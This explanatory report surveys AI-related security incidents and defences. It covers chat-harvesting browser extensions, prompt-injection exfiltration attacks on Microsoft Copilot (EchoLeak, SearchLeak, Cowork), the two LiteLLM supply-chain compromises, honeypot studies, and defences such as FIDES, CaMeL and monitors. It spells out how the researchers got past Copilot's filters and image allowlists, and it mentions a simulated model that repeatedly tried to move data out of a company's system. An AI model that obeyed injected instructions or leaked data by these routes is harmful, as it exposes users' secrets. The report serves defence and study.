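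Unlike the exposure of an open database, this collection was deliberate. *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* (Goodin, 2025) says that the extensions sold the conversations for marketing, while The Decoder says only that they may have. Outsiders can check the extensions' code to see what leaves the browser, but they can't follow the data after it reaches a broker.

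The stores' badges gave users little protection. Seven of the eight extensions had a "Featured" badge, which is supposed to mean that Google or Microsoft has judged the extension to meet the company's standards. All eight were still available when Goodin reported on them.

Soon afterwards, OX Security reported two more Chrome extensions, with about 900,000 users between them, that copied conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Their developers presented them as AI assistants, so users had a good reason to give them access to chats.

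Safeguards at the provider, such as deleting conversations immediately or processing them in an enclave, can't prevent this kind of exposure because the extension can copy the text from the page. Employers can restrict which extensions staff install, and users can remove extensions they don't need or use a separate browser without extensions for sensitive chats.

### Answers that contact an outside server

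An assistant that can read private files may also send out their contents. Suppose the developer's employer gives her Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search her email and documents. A stranger sends her an email containing a prompt injection, and Copilot retrieves that email along with others when she later asks about her work.

The injected text instructs the model to find a password in another message and include it in an image address that points to the stranger's server. To display the answer, the developer's browser requests the image from that address, which sends the password to the server. The developer may see a missing image or nothing unusual.

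This attack works only if hostile text reaches the model, private data enters the answer, and the program displaying the answer contacts an outside server. Blocking any one of these steps keeps the password private. General defences against injected instructions focus on the first two steps, while the display program controls the third.

Researchers at Aim Security disclosed an attack that followed this pattern, EchoLeak, in June 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft was already using a filter to detect injected instructions, removing links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and allowing the page to load images only from an approved list of servers.

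The researchers got past all of these. They worded the instructions as if for the email's human reader, so the filter didn't recognise them as an attack. They wrote the web address in a less common notation that Copilot didn't remove. For the image, they used a Microsoft server on the approved list that fetches content from other addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a later attack on the same product by researchers at the security company Varonis. The victim has to click a link, but it leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters against fraudulent links are unlikely to block it. The link contains instructions that Copilot treats as the user's question, and these can make Copilot search for emails, meeting details or login codes.

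SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists two further flaws that let the data out. One was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Presumably the browser acted on part of the answer before Copilot had made it safe. The other let the attacker use Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to send a request to an outside server, much as EchoLeak had used another Microsoft server.

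Copilot Cowork is an agent that can act on a user's files and messages with the user's permissions. It could send emails to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Nobody else receives these emails, but they could contain external images that send a request to an outside server when the user opens the message, as Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

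The agent could also obtain links that let anyone download files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, without a login. An attacker could therefore download a whole file using a single link, instead of having to fit the document's contents into the address of an image. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the original report, says the attack often succeeded even when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest models.

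| Attack | How hostile text reached the model | What contacted the outside server |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | In an email that Copilot retrieved | An image in the answer, through a Microsoft server on the approved list |
| SearchLeak | In a link that the user clicked | Part of the answer, through Bing |
| Copilot Cowork | In material that the agent read | An image in a message that the agent sent to the user |

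### What the fixes changed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. It also fixed SearchLeak on its servers at the start of June 2026, about two weeks before Varonis published its findings. Customers didn't have to do anything, and according to Let's Data Science's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, nobody had observed a real attack. Outsiders can't inspect changes on Microsoft's servers, so it is hard to tell which steps of each attack the fix blocked.

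SearchLeak suggests that the EchoLeak fix was narrow. A year after Microsoft's 2025 fix, a page showing Copilot's answers could still reach an outside server through another Microsoft service. Removing one such service from the approved list blocks the last step of the attack only until someone finds another service that works. Blocking all images from addresses the model wrote would close the whole route, but users would lose some images they wanted.

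PromptArmor blames the Cowork attack on the automatic approval of messages. Asking the user first would give her a chance to stop the attack, but she might well approve an email to herself that looked like an ordinary summary. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would stop the attack even if she approved the email. The login-free links are a separate weakness, and an agent that couldn't create them would have less to leak.

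### How incidents come to light

The databases and shared chats contained real people's conversations, whereas researchers staged the Copilot attacks themselves. Those attacks prove that the products had the flaws but don't show how many people, if any, were harmed. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but these scores don't measure how much harm the flaw has done.

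Which incidents become known depends largely on where people look. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company was in the news, and Reddit users happened to try the right search phrase. Researchers may never examine a small company with a similarly open database. Outsiders also cannot detect an employee reading stored chats, so this kind of exposure rarely appears in such reports.

Many of the organizations that look for exposed conversations also have products to promote. Wiz's report ends with an offer to demonstrate its product, and Malwarebytes advertises its own VPN below its article on Chat & Ask AI. Cybernews' article on 302.ai carries a summary by nexos.ai, which, like 302.ai, sells access to many models through one platform. These interests may influence which cases get attention and how alarming they sound. But they give little reason to doubt that the databases were open, since DeepSeek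 and Codeway closed theirs after the warnings.

The reports also can't show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many comparable services were secure. Harry came closest to providing a rate when he scanned 200 iPhone apps for the Firebase error and found it in 103. If he had picked the apps at random, the true share would probably lie between 45 and 58%. But heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that Firehound, the public register of his findings, has unclear selection criteria and appears to focus on AI apps. The register showed accessible data for 196 of its 198 apps, a high share that is expected because it lists insecure apps.

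The reported sizes of these leaks are hard to compare because they count different things: a million log entries at DeepSeek, 300 million messages at Chat & Ask AI, and 17.6 million files, mostly media, at 302.ai. It matters more to users whether a leak connects a name with a sensitive conversation, and none of these totals shows how often that happened.

Reports are even less reliable about whether anyone misused the exposed data. When a report mentions no misuse, it usually means only that the researchers had no way to observe it. Cybernews, for example, could see that 302.ai's files were open, but it would have needed the storage service's access records to know who else had downloaded them. A company may not keep such records long enough, and it has little incentive to publish what they show.

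## Reports of compromised gateway software and stolen keys

A company can avoid dishonest resellers by running its own gateway, as the developer's employer does, but it then depends on the security of the gateway software. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines they were installed on. Other attackers broke into gateways through flaws in ordinary versions.

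### What a gateway holds

The employer's gateway needs a key for each model provider to forward everyone's requests. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, one LiteLLM installation can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, and may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to its internal tools. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) also lists the database password and the key that decrypts stored credentials. An attacker who takes over the machine gets all of these.

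A thief can use or sell keys without reading anyone's conversations, but an attacker who controls the gateway can also read prompts and rewrite answers, as a dishonest router can. A filter that checks prompts can't detect a rewritten answer because it runs before the answer exists.

### The poisoned scanner

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4, on 19 March 2026. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label that the project's owners can move to different code, so people who requested an older version by one of those tags received the attackers' code.

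LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated process that tests, builds and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that together let the attackers in. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the token for PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python packages.

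Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers used the same servers against another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS, on 23 March. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM may have been compromised mainly because it used Trivy, though the keys on its users' machines made it valuable to the attackers.

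### Two releases on 24 March

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing the project's normal release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in this version was in the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for an unrelated program.

Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines.

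The startup file led to the attack's discovery. The malware apparently started new Python processes, each of which ran the file again, and they multiplied until a machine at FutureSearch crashed. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. The attackers then flooded the public report with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it.

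LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would mean until about 11:19. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The longer period is more plausible, since the shorter one would have ended half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, a longer window than its own estimate.

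People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version, including some who got it only as part of installing another program. LiteLLM's cloud service was unaffected. Its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it needs, was also unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components.

### Stolen credentials and exposed conversations

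In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The similarity of the two figures is weak confirmation if both companies analysed the same stolen data.

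24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report, adds that the attackers collected credentials from 434,000 automated build pipelines. It also reports that Hudson Rock examined 195 terabytes of data, more than a thousand times the size of the 153-gigabyte archive. That would be about 450 megabytes per pipeline, far more than a set of keys takes up. The archive's size works out to about 350 kilobytes per pipeline, which is more plausible for malware that collected credentials.

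A company's domain in the archive also doesn't prove that the company itself installed LiteLLM. For example, the attackers could have found a login to the company's server on a contractor's laptop.

None of these figures counts exposed conversations. The malware that LiteLLM describes collected credentials, not prompts or answers. A thief could have used a stolen database password to read conversations that a gateway had stored, but the archive can't show whether or how often anyone did this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in August that some of the stolen keys still worked, although affected organisations had claimed to have replaced them.

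### The second compromise

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed Docker images, a private repository for releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Attackers still got a malicious version, 1.107.0, through this process on 21 October.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the causes. On 27 May, somebody put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's installation of an experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

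An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub token that it used to propose changes to code. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but this token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave the attacker full control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then altered automated processes in those repositories to reveal two engineers' tokens.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish a release together. IT-Administrator says this was a temporary measure to deliver bug fixes daily. The software could only check that two accounts were used, so the attacker was able to start the release with one engineer's token and approve it with another's.

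The altered pipeline took its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real one, BerriAI/litellm, by a hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A customer who checked the Docker image's signature would therefore have found it valid.

The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times. Many downloads were probably automated, so the number of affected people or companies is unknown. This time the official Docker images were infected too, including the one labelled "latest", which some users install automatically.

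The new malware also took browser cookies and looked for the login files of coding agents, including Codex and Claude. It tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database, but Help Net Security cautions that the code shows what the attackers wanted, not whether they succeeded.

About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen AWS keys to see which models they could reach through Bedrock. Security companies call using stolen access to run models LLMjacking. Thieves may charge others for services that run on this access, as in Permiso's experiment with a published key, but no report traces the October keys to a reseller.

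LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, the company believed the intruder had taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal gateway. It had seen Claude Code put users' tokens into responses, and a gateway that records responses would store those tokens. Two days later, LiteLLM published the account of the forgotten master key and warned that its earlier updates contained mistakes. By then, Help Net Security and IT-Administrator had repeated the first explanation, so their reports are not independent evidence for it.

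### Flaws in ordinary versions

A gateway can also leak keys without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM found that a custom guardrail, a filter that an organisation adds to its gateway, could cause plaintext API keys to appear in the logs. This happened if the filter returned the whole request with its verdict, because the gateway logged everything the filter returned. Administrators and people with access to the monitoring system could then read the keys. LiteLLM doesn't know how long the problem had existed.

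Other flaws helped outsiders or ordinary users take over the gateway. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks API keys. It allowed SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a request as a command. LiteLLM (2026) fixed it in version 1.83.7. Obsidian Security found a series of flaws that let a user with few permissions become an administrator and run code on the server. LiteLLM had fixed all of them by 25 April.

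Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* describes two more flaws that the security company Check Point discovered. One let even a read-only user take over the gateway. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to a different server and capture the provider keys sent with them. That server would normally receive the prompt too, and could return its own answer. A filter on the gateway that had already approved the prompt would not block the redirected request.

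LiteLLM fixed both by version 1.83.9. Some companies may still run an older copy without knowing it, because many other products include LiteLLM.

Judging each flaw separately can understate the danger. In April, LiteLLM wrote that attackers needed a valid key to exploit a weakness in the function that tests connections to outside tools. But according to Wiz, attackers could combine a flaw in that function with another that bypassed the login to run code on the server without a key. The login bypass worked only in certain configurations. Wiz adds that other researchers have linked attacks using this combination to Qilin, a ransomware group.

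### Ninety days of decoys

Wiz collected data from decoy servers, called honeypots, for 90 days to see what attackers do with AI software they find on the internet. The servers imitated LiteLLM, the model-running program Ollama, and several programs for building agents or storing their data.

Some intruders attacked LiteLLM through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools. One flaw let them log in with any password. Another let them submit a fake tool whose start-up command installed a cryptocurrency miner. The fake tool then replied as expected, so the gateway reported a successful connection test.

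In other attacks, intruders apparently sent prompts to agents, hoping that one would run a command that looked up a unique domain name. From the lookup, the attackers could learn that the command had run even if the agent's answer revealed nothing. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts and reconstructed a likely version from the processes that ran. The evidence that commands ran is therefore stronger than the evidence of how the attackers triggered them.

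The intruders also knew how LiteLLM works internally. They read its master key from the running program's memory instead of searching the disk, where it wasn't stored. On decoys that still used the default master key, they asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. On another decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's usual settings folder.

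Wiz doesn't say how many decoys it ran or how many attacks they received, so the study can't show how often a real gateway comes under attack. Decoys with default passwords and known flaws also attract intruders who would fail against a well-maintained server.

Most of the successful attacks that Wiz describes in detail aimed to steal computing power or keys. This doesn't mean that attackers have no interest in conversations, because Wiz doesn't mention any real users' traffic on its decoys. Without such traffic, an intruder would have had few conversations to read and no answers worth changing.

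### Safeguards and their costs

The two LiteLLM compromises show what several common precautions could have done.

| Precaution | In March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM fixes the version of Trivy in its pipeline | Keeps the malicious scanner out | No effect |
| LiteLLM publishes with short-lived credentials | Makes a stolen token useless soon afterwards | No effect, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |
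| LiteLLM gives each task its own limited credentials | Keeps the publishing token away from the scanner | Keeps the agent platform's token from controlling every repository |
| Users fix the version of LiteLLM they install | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
| Users wait a few days before installing a new release | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |

Pinning software means fixing the version used. Pinning Trivy's GitHub component to a hash of its code would have protected users, but pinning it to a tag would not have, because the attackers moved the tags.

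The October download figures suggest that pinning, or something with the same effect, protected many users. LiteLLM normally receives about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in an hour and 40 minutes. If downloads continued at that rate during the attack, only about a fifth were of the malicious version.

Pinning a software version becomes dangerous if nobody updates the pin. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to return to version 1.82.6 or earlier until it released a verified new version. A company that followed this advice and never upgraded would have kept the SQL injection flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7.

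Waiting to install new releases has the same drawback. After the March attack, FutureSearch (2026) began staying a release or two behind. It later had a billing problem after installing an older version of LiteLLM, although a newer version with the fix had been out for three weeks. Delaying security fixes can be riskier, because attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM now plans to give customers the most serious fixes privately before it publishes them. A company could reasonably wait a few days before installing new features but install security fixes at once.

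The length of the delay matters too. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. But LiteLLM's pipeline ran the poisoned Trivy five days after its release, so a three-day wait by itself would not have kept it out. Waiting also relies on someone else to find the malware first. In March, someone found it quickly because it crashed a machine, but better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

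Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If the stolen AWS keys had expired after an hour, they would have been useless when the attackers began testing them in October. The master key from May would also have stopped working long before then if LiteLLM had set it to expire after a month. However, malware that remains on a machine can collect each new key as the old one expires.

Separate provider keys for each application make it easier to find the source of a leak and to cancel one key without stopping everything else. If the employer's coding agent and its customer chatbot used different keys, unexpected charges on one key would show which application to investigate. A spending limit on each key would cap the bill a thief could run up. But if the gateway stores all of these keys in the same database, an attacker who takes over the gateway still gets all of them.

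## Software checks on requests, responses and actions

A developer who can't be sure that every machine handling her requests is trustworthy can still check the requests that leave her laptop, the responses that come back, and the actions her agent takes on them. Most of the software for this needs no help from the router or the provider.

### Filters for secrets

A filter for secrets searches each outgoing request for text that looks like a credential, then removes the text or blocks the request. Many credentials have a fixed format, so a short list of patterns can find them. The filter has to run before the request reaches the first machine that shouldn't receive the secret. A filter on the developer's laptop would keep her cloud key from the gateway, the router and the provider, while one on her employer's gateway would keep it only from the router and the provider.

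Some tasks need the key, such as uploading a file to the company's storage. The filter can then send a placeholder instead and put the real key back when the model's command arrives. But a dishonest router could return a command that sends the placeholder to the router's own server, and the filter would fill in the real key. The filter should therefore restore a key only in commands to the service the key belongs to.

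Confidential text without a fixed format is harder to detect. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out that people can get past rules by rewording the text, while classifiers that judge meaning raise more false alarms. Filters on company computers also don't detect when an employee pastes a document into a chatbot on her own phone.

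### Marked documents

Raz and colleagues propose hiding an identifier in sensitive documents. When someone uploads or pastes the text, a filter at the AI company would extract the identifier and block or flag the upload before the model processes it.

A company can hide an identifier in existing documents using marks that readers can't see, such as unusual space characters, characters with no width, or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. For example, if an ordinary space stands for 0 and a look-alike for 1, 128 gaps between words can hold a 128-bit identifier. The company can also plant invented documents as bait. The language model GPT-2 writes their text, and the identifier determines which of several plausible words comes next. Anyone with the same model can recover the identifier from the choice of words, even after software has replaced all the unusual characters.

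In tests, the filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine clean-up of the text. When changes deliberately targeted the marks, invented documents that combined both methods kept 97% of their identifiers, but a bad combination kept none because its methods interfered with each other. The filter raised no false alarms, as expected, because each identifier includes a cryptographic check value that ordinary text would almost never contain by chance.

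The researchers also simulated ransomware that sends a victim's files to a language model to decide which are valuable. The filter blocked the ransomware while it was still examining files, before it encrypted any. A criminal could avoid the filter by running a model on his own machine or by using an AI company that didn't take part.

The design does little against a dishonest router, because the router reads the document before the filter receives it. The AI company also receives the document, though it could delete the upload at once. The design is mainly useful for alerting an organisation that a particular file has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

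### Three checks on the answer

A client can also check the model's answer without the provider's help, and Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do this. The first is a policy gate, which blocks any shell command (a text command to the operating system) that downloads from a domain or installs a package not on an approved list. The second is anomaly screening, which scores each tool call on features such as risky command patterns and how random its arguments look. The third is an append-only log, where the client can add entries but can't change old ones.

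*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results, which come from artificial data that the researchers' own scripts generated.

| Defence | Malicious commands | Swapped package names | Attacks triggered by a condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% false alarms |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% false alarms |
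| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |

The gate's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it stops attacks in general, because every attack in the test broke one of its rules. It missed every sample when the attackers put their code on an approved domain or had an ordinary-looking command run a script already on the machine. It also wrongly blocked ten of 1,000 harmless commands, but these errors are easier to fix because all ten were downloads from mirror sites missing from the list of approved domains.

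The package list matters as much as the domain list because a swapped package usually comes from the same public registry as the real one, so a gate that checked only domains would let it through. The study describes the gate as checking only domains in one place and as also checking packages in another, but the 100% in the second column makes sense only if the gate checks packages.

Anomaly screening would be hard to use to block tool calls. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, a screen with these error rates would raise about 76 alarms for each malicious command it caught. At a stricter setting with a 1% false alarm rate, the screen flagged only 43.5% of malicious commands and almost no swapped packages. The researchers suggest using it to decide which calls to review first.

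The log stores the request, the response, the router's address and a hash of the raw response. A company can use it to help identify the sessions that passed through a router later found to be malicious. But the log also creates another copy of the conversation, so the client should remove secrets before writing to the log.

An attacker can evade each of these defences by sending a command that looks permitted or ordinary, or by acting before anyone reads the log. None of the defences protects a secret that has already reached the router in a request.

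### A wider range of malicious calls

Fu and colleagues tested a similar gate on the 400 malicious tool calls they had written for their study of coding agents. They also had four language models review each call before it ran. The models received a short description of the task and the recent tool calls, and the researchers queried them directly instead of through the router. The ranges in the table cover the four levels of disguise described earlier.

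| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Ordinary calls blocked per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of domains and packages | 31–44% | 19–24 |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 13–17 |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 6–7 |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 35–49 |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 10–13 |

The lists did much worse here than in the test by Liu and colleagues, mainly because many of the calls, such as those that wrote faulty code into a file, did not download or install anything. The two results are therefore compatible. This kind of gate stops attacks that use an unapproved domain or package, but few others.

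In these tests, changes to existing files also never triggered a review. Such changes made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so no reviewer could have blocked more than 88% of the total. Newer or larger models might judge the other calls better, but they would not receive these 49 either.

Most reviewers blocked the largest share of malicious calls when the router replaced the whole answer with one. They blocked a smaller share when the router kept or imitated the original answer, which suggests that what surrounds a call affects how they judge it. But the lists ignore explanations, and their results also varied by 13 points, so some of the variation must come from elsewhere in the set-up.

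### Limits on what an action can do

Other controls limit the damage from a bad command even if nothing detects it. If the cloud key in the developer's configuration file only allows reading one folder, an attacker who obtains it can't start servers or delete backups. If the agent's account can't publish software, no tool call can publish a malicious release. These limits work whether the bad command comes from a tampering router, a prompt injection or an error by the model.

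A human reviewer can also stop a bad command from any of these sources, but the approval window should show the exact command, because a router that substitutes its own command can reword the model's explanation to match.

How well a limit on network destinations works depends on which program enforces it. The agent harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls. *AGATE* (2026) calls it the natural place to enforce rules because every action the model proposes passes through it, but adds that other processes and remote services can have effects that a check on the tool call doesn't detect. For example, only the operating system or a firewall can block a connection that an installed package opens by itself.

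A firewall can check where data is going but usually not what it contains. If it allows a code-sharing site because the developer needs it, a malicious package could upload her files to an attacker's account there. *AGATE* describes attacks that split the harm across several steps, each legitimate on its own, such as reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message. A check that examines each step separately may approve them all.

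The program that displays an answer also needs limits. EchoLeak got past a list of approved servers, so a safer rule is to load the application's own images but show any address the model writes as plain text, including in messages that an agent sends.

### Labels that follow the data

A list of approved recipients might allow both the developer's manager and an outside customer, because she writes to both. Checking a recipient against the list doesn't show whether the choice came from her or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control can distinguish the two cases because it records where each piece of data came from.

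*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction for the agent to forward her top email to an outside address.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can list who may read them. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result:

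readers(*a*, *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Suppose the agent finds two emails, one from a colleague and one from the attacker.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The manager's address, from the company directory | Trusted | Anyone |
| The colleague's email | Trusted | User, colleague, manager |
| The attacker's email | Untrusted | Anyone |
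| A summary of both emails | Untrusted | User, colleague, manager |

Suppose also that the policy allows an email to be sent only if the address is trusted and its owner is allowed to read the message. The agent can send the summary to the manager, because the address comes from the directory and the manager may read both emails. If the attacker's text persuades a model to use the outside address, the policy engine refuses to send, because that address carries the untrusted label of the email it came from. The engine doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

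The policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message, so the attacker's email can still distort the summary. The manager might read that the project is finished when it isn't.

### How the agent works with text it must not obey

The main model in an agent chooses the tool calls. If that model read the attacker's email, everything it wrote afterwards could depend on the email, so FIDES would have to treat all of that output as untrusted. The agent then couldn't send even the legitimate summary.

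FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary into another variable. If the main model needs a fact from the email, the second model has to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The attacker may still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into the answer.

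CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich also presented in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data. The plan is a Python program. A special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. In the email example, the plan would name the manager as recipient before any model reads the emails.

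Both designs have trouble with tasks in which the data should decide what happens. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data are *d*. The task is data-independent if some sequence works whatever the data are:

⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

For some tasks, the sequence of actions can be fixed in advance, such as looking up emails, summarising them and sending the result to the manager. This isn't possible for "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the right actions depend on what the list contains. The agent has to let text from the app influence its choice of tools, so an attacker who can add an entry to the list can influence that choice too. Someone then has to decide which influence is acceptable.

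FIDES also gives a weaker guarantee than non-interference, which requires that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can see. It tracks data that flows directly into a tool call, so it can miss a secret that leaks through the choice between two harmless calls. Costa and colleagues consider this kind of tracking enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, with 629 test cases. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The security therefore depends on the policy checks, while the variables and the second model let the agent finish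 more tasks under a strict policy.

With the policy on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic agent reads untrusted text early, after which the policy forbids many of its remaining steps. With the policy off, the extra steps in FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Stronger models seem to handle this indirect way of working better, so the reduction may have shrunk since 2025.

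*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with little change in the number of tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of completed tasks comparatively modest, and says that CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request after that text, or restrict the available tools.

These figures depend on the policies, which people have to write for each tool. A company with hundreds of internal tools would have to decide which ones return trusted data and which have effects outside the company. If someone labels a shared folder as trusted even though customers can upload files to it, an attacker's instructions in those files will also be labeled as trusted, and the guarantee will no longer cover them.

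### Later designs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents that pass work to each other. One agent might query a database and hand the result to another that coordinates the task. If that result contains an injected instruction, both agents must treat it as data that can't change their plans.

Other designs try to reduce the work of writing policies. Han describes ClawGuard as deriving the permitted actions from the user's stated goal before the agent reads any tool output, so an injection can't influence the rules. SIEVE records which tools should follow each other and where their arguments come from. It uses these records for fixed checks and sends only the operations that fail to a language model, so the model's mistakes affect fewer calls. DRIFT uses a planner to set limits on actions and data, and another component to isolate injected text.

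The design by Wu and colleagues with a provably secure monitor, described earlier, makes the more pessimistic assumption that the model itself is the attacker, knows all the rules and may split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps. The monitor translates each proposed action into logical statements and uses a program called a solver to test whether they are consistent with the safety rules. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average, so speed does not prevent its use.

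In one simulation, a model tried for 12 rounds to move data out of a company's system, then stopped and stated that the goal was impossible. Wu and colleagues chose both scenarios themselves, and the rules covered the actions that mattered in them. A coding agent can take far more actions, and someone would have to express the dangerous ones in logic.

### A plan altered on the way

CaMeL and FIDES protect the agent from hostile text in emails, documents and tool results, but they assume that the model's own answers are genuine. Costa and colleagues state that they trust the model and the instructions it receives, and that they assume the attacker can't observe the traffic between agent and model. However, a router can observe and change that traffic.

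Suppose the user's agent reaches its planning model through a malicious router. The model writes a plan that sends the summary to her manager, and the router replaces the manager's address with an attacker's. The interpreter treats the new address as trusted because it appears in the plan, which is supposed to come only from the user's request. The first condition of the email policy therefore no longer stops the message.

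The condition on readers might still stop it, because the router's operator isn't allowed to read the emails. But the operator has already seen them, since the second model also receives the emails through the router. The labels don't prevent this because they control only what reaches a tool, and the agent has to send text to a model before it can call one.

Luo and colleagues tested several of these defences against a tampering router, using AgentDojo and Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases. The agent completed 87.2% of the users' tasks when it was not under attack.

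| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text with delimiters | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after it | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| Known-answer detection, which tests whether text diverts a model | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Provider's signature, checked before the agent acts | 0% | About 81% |

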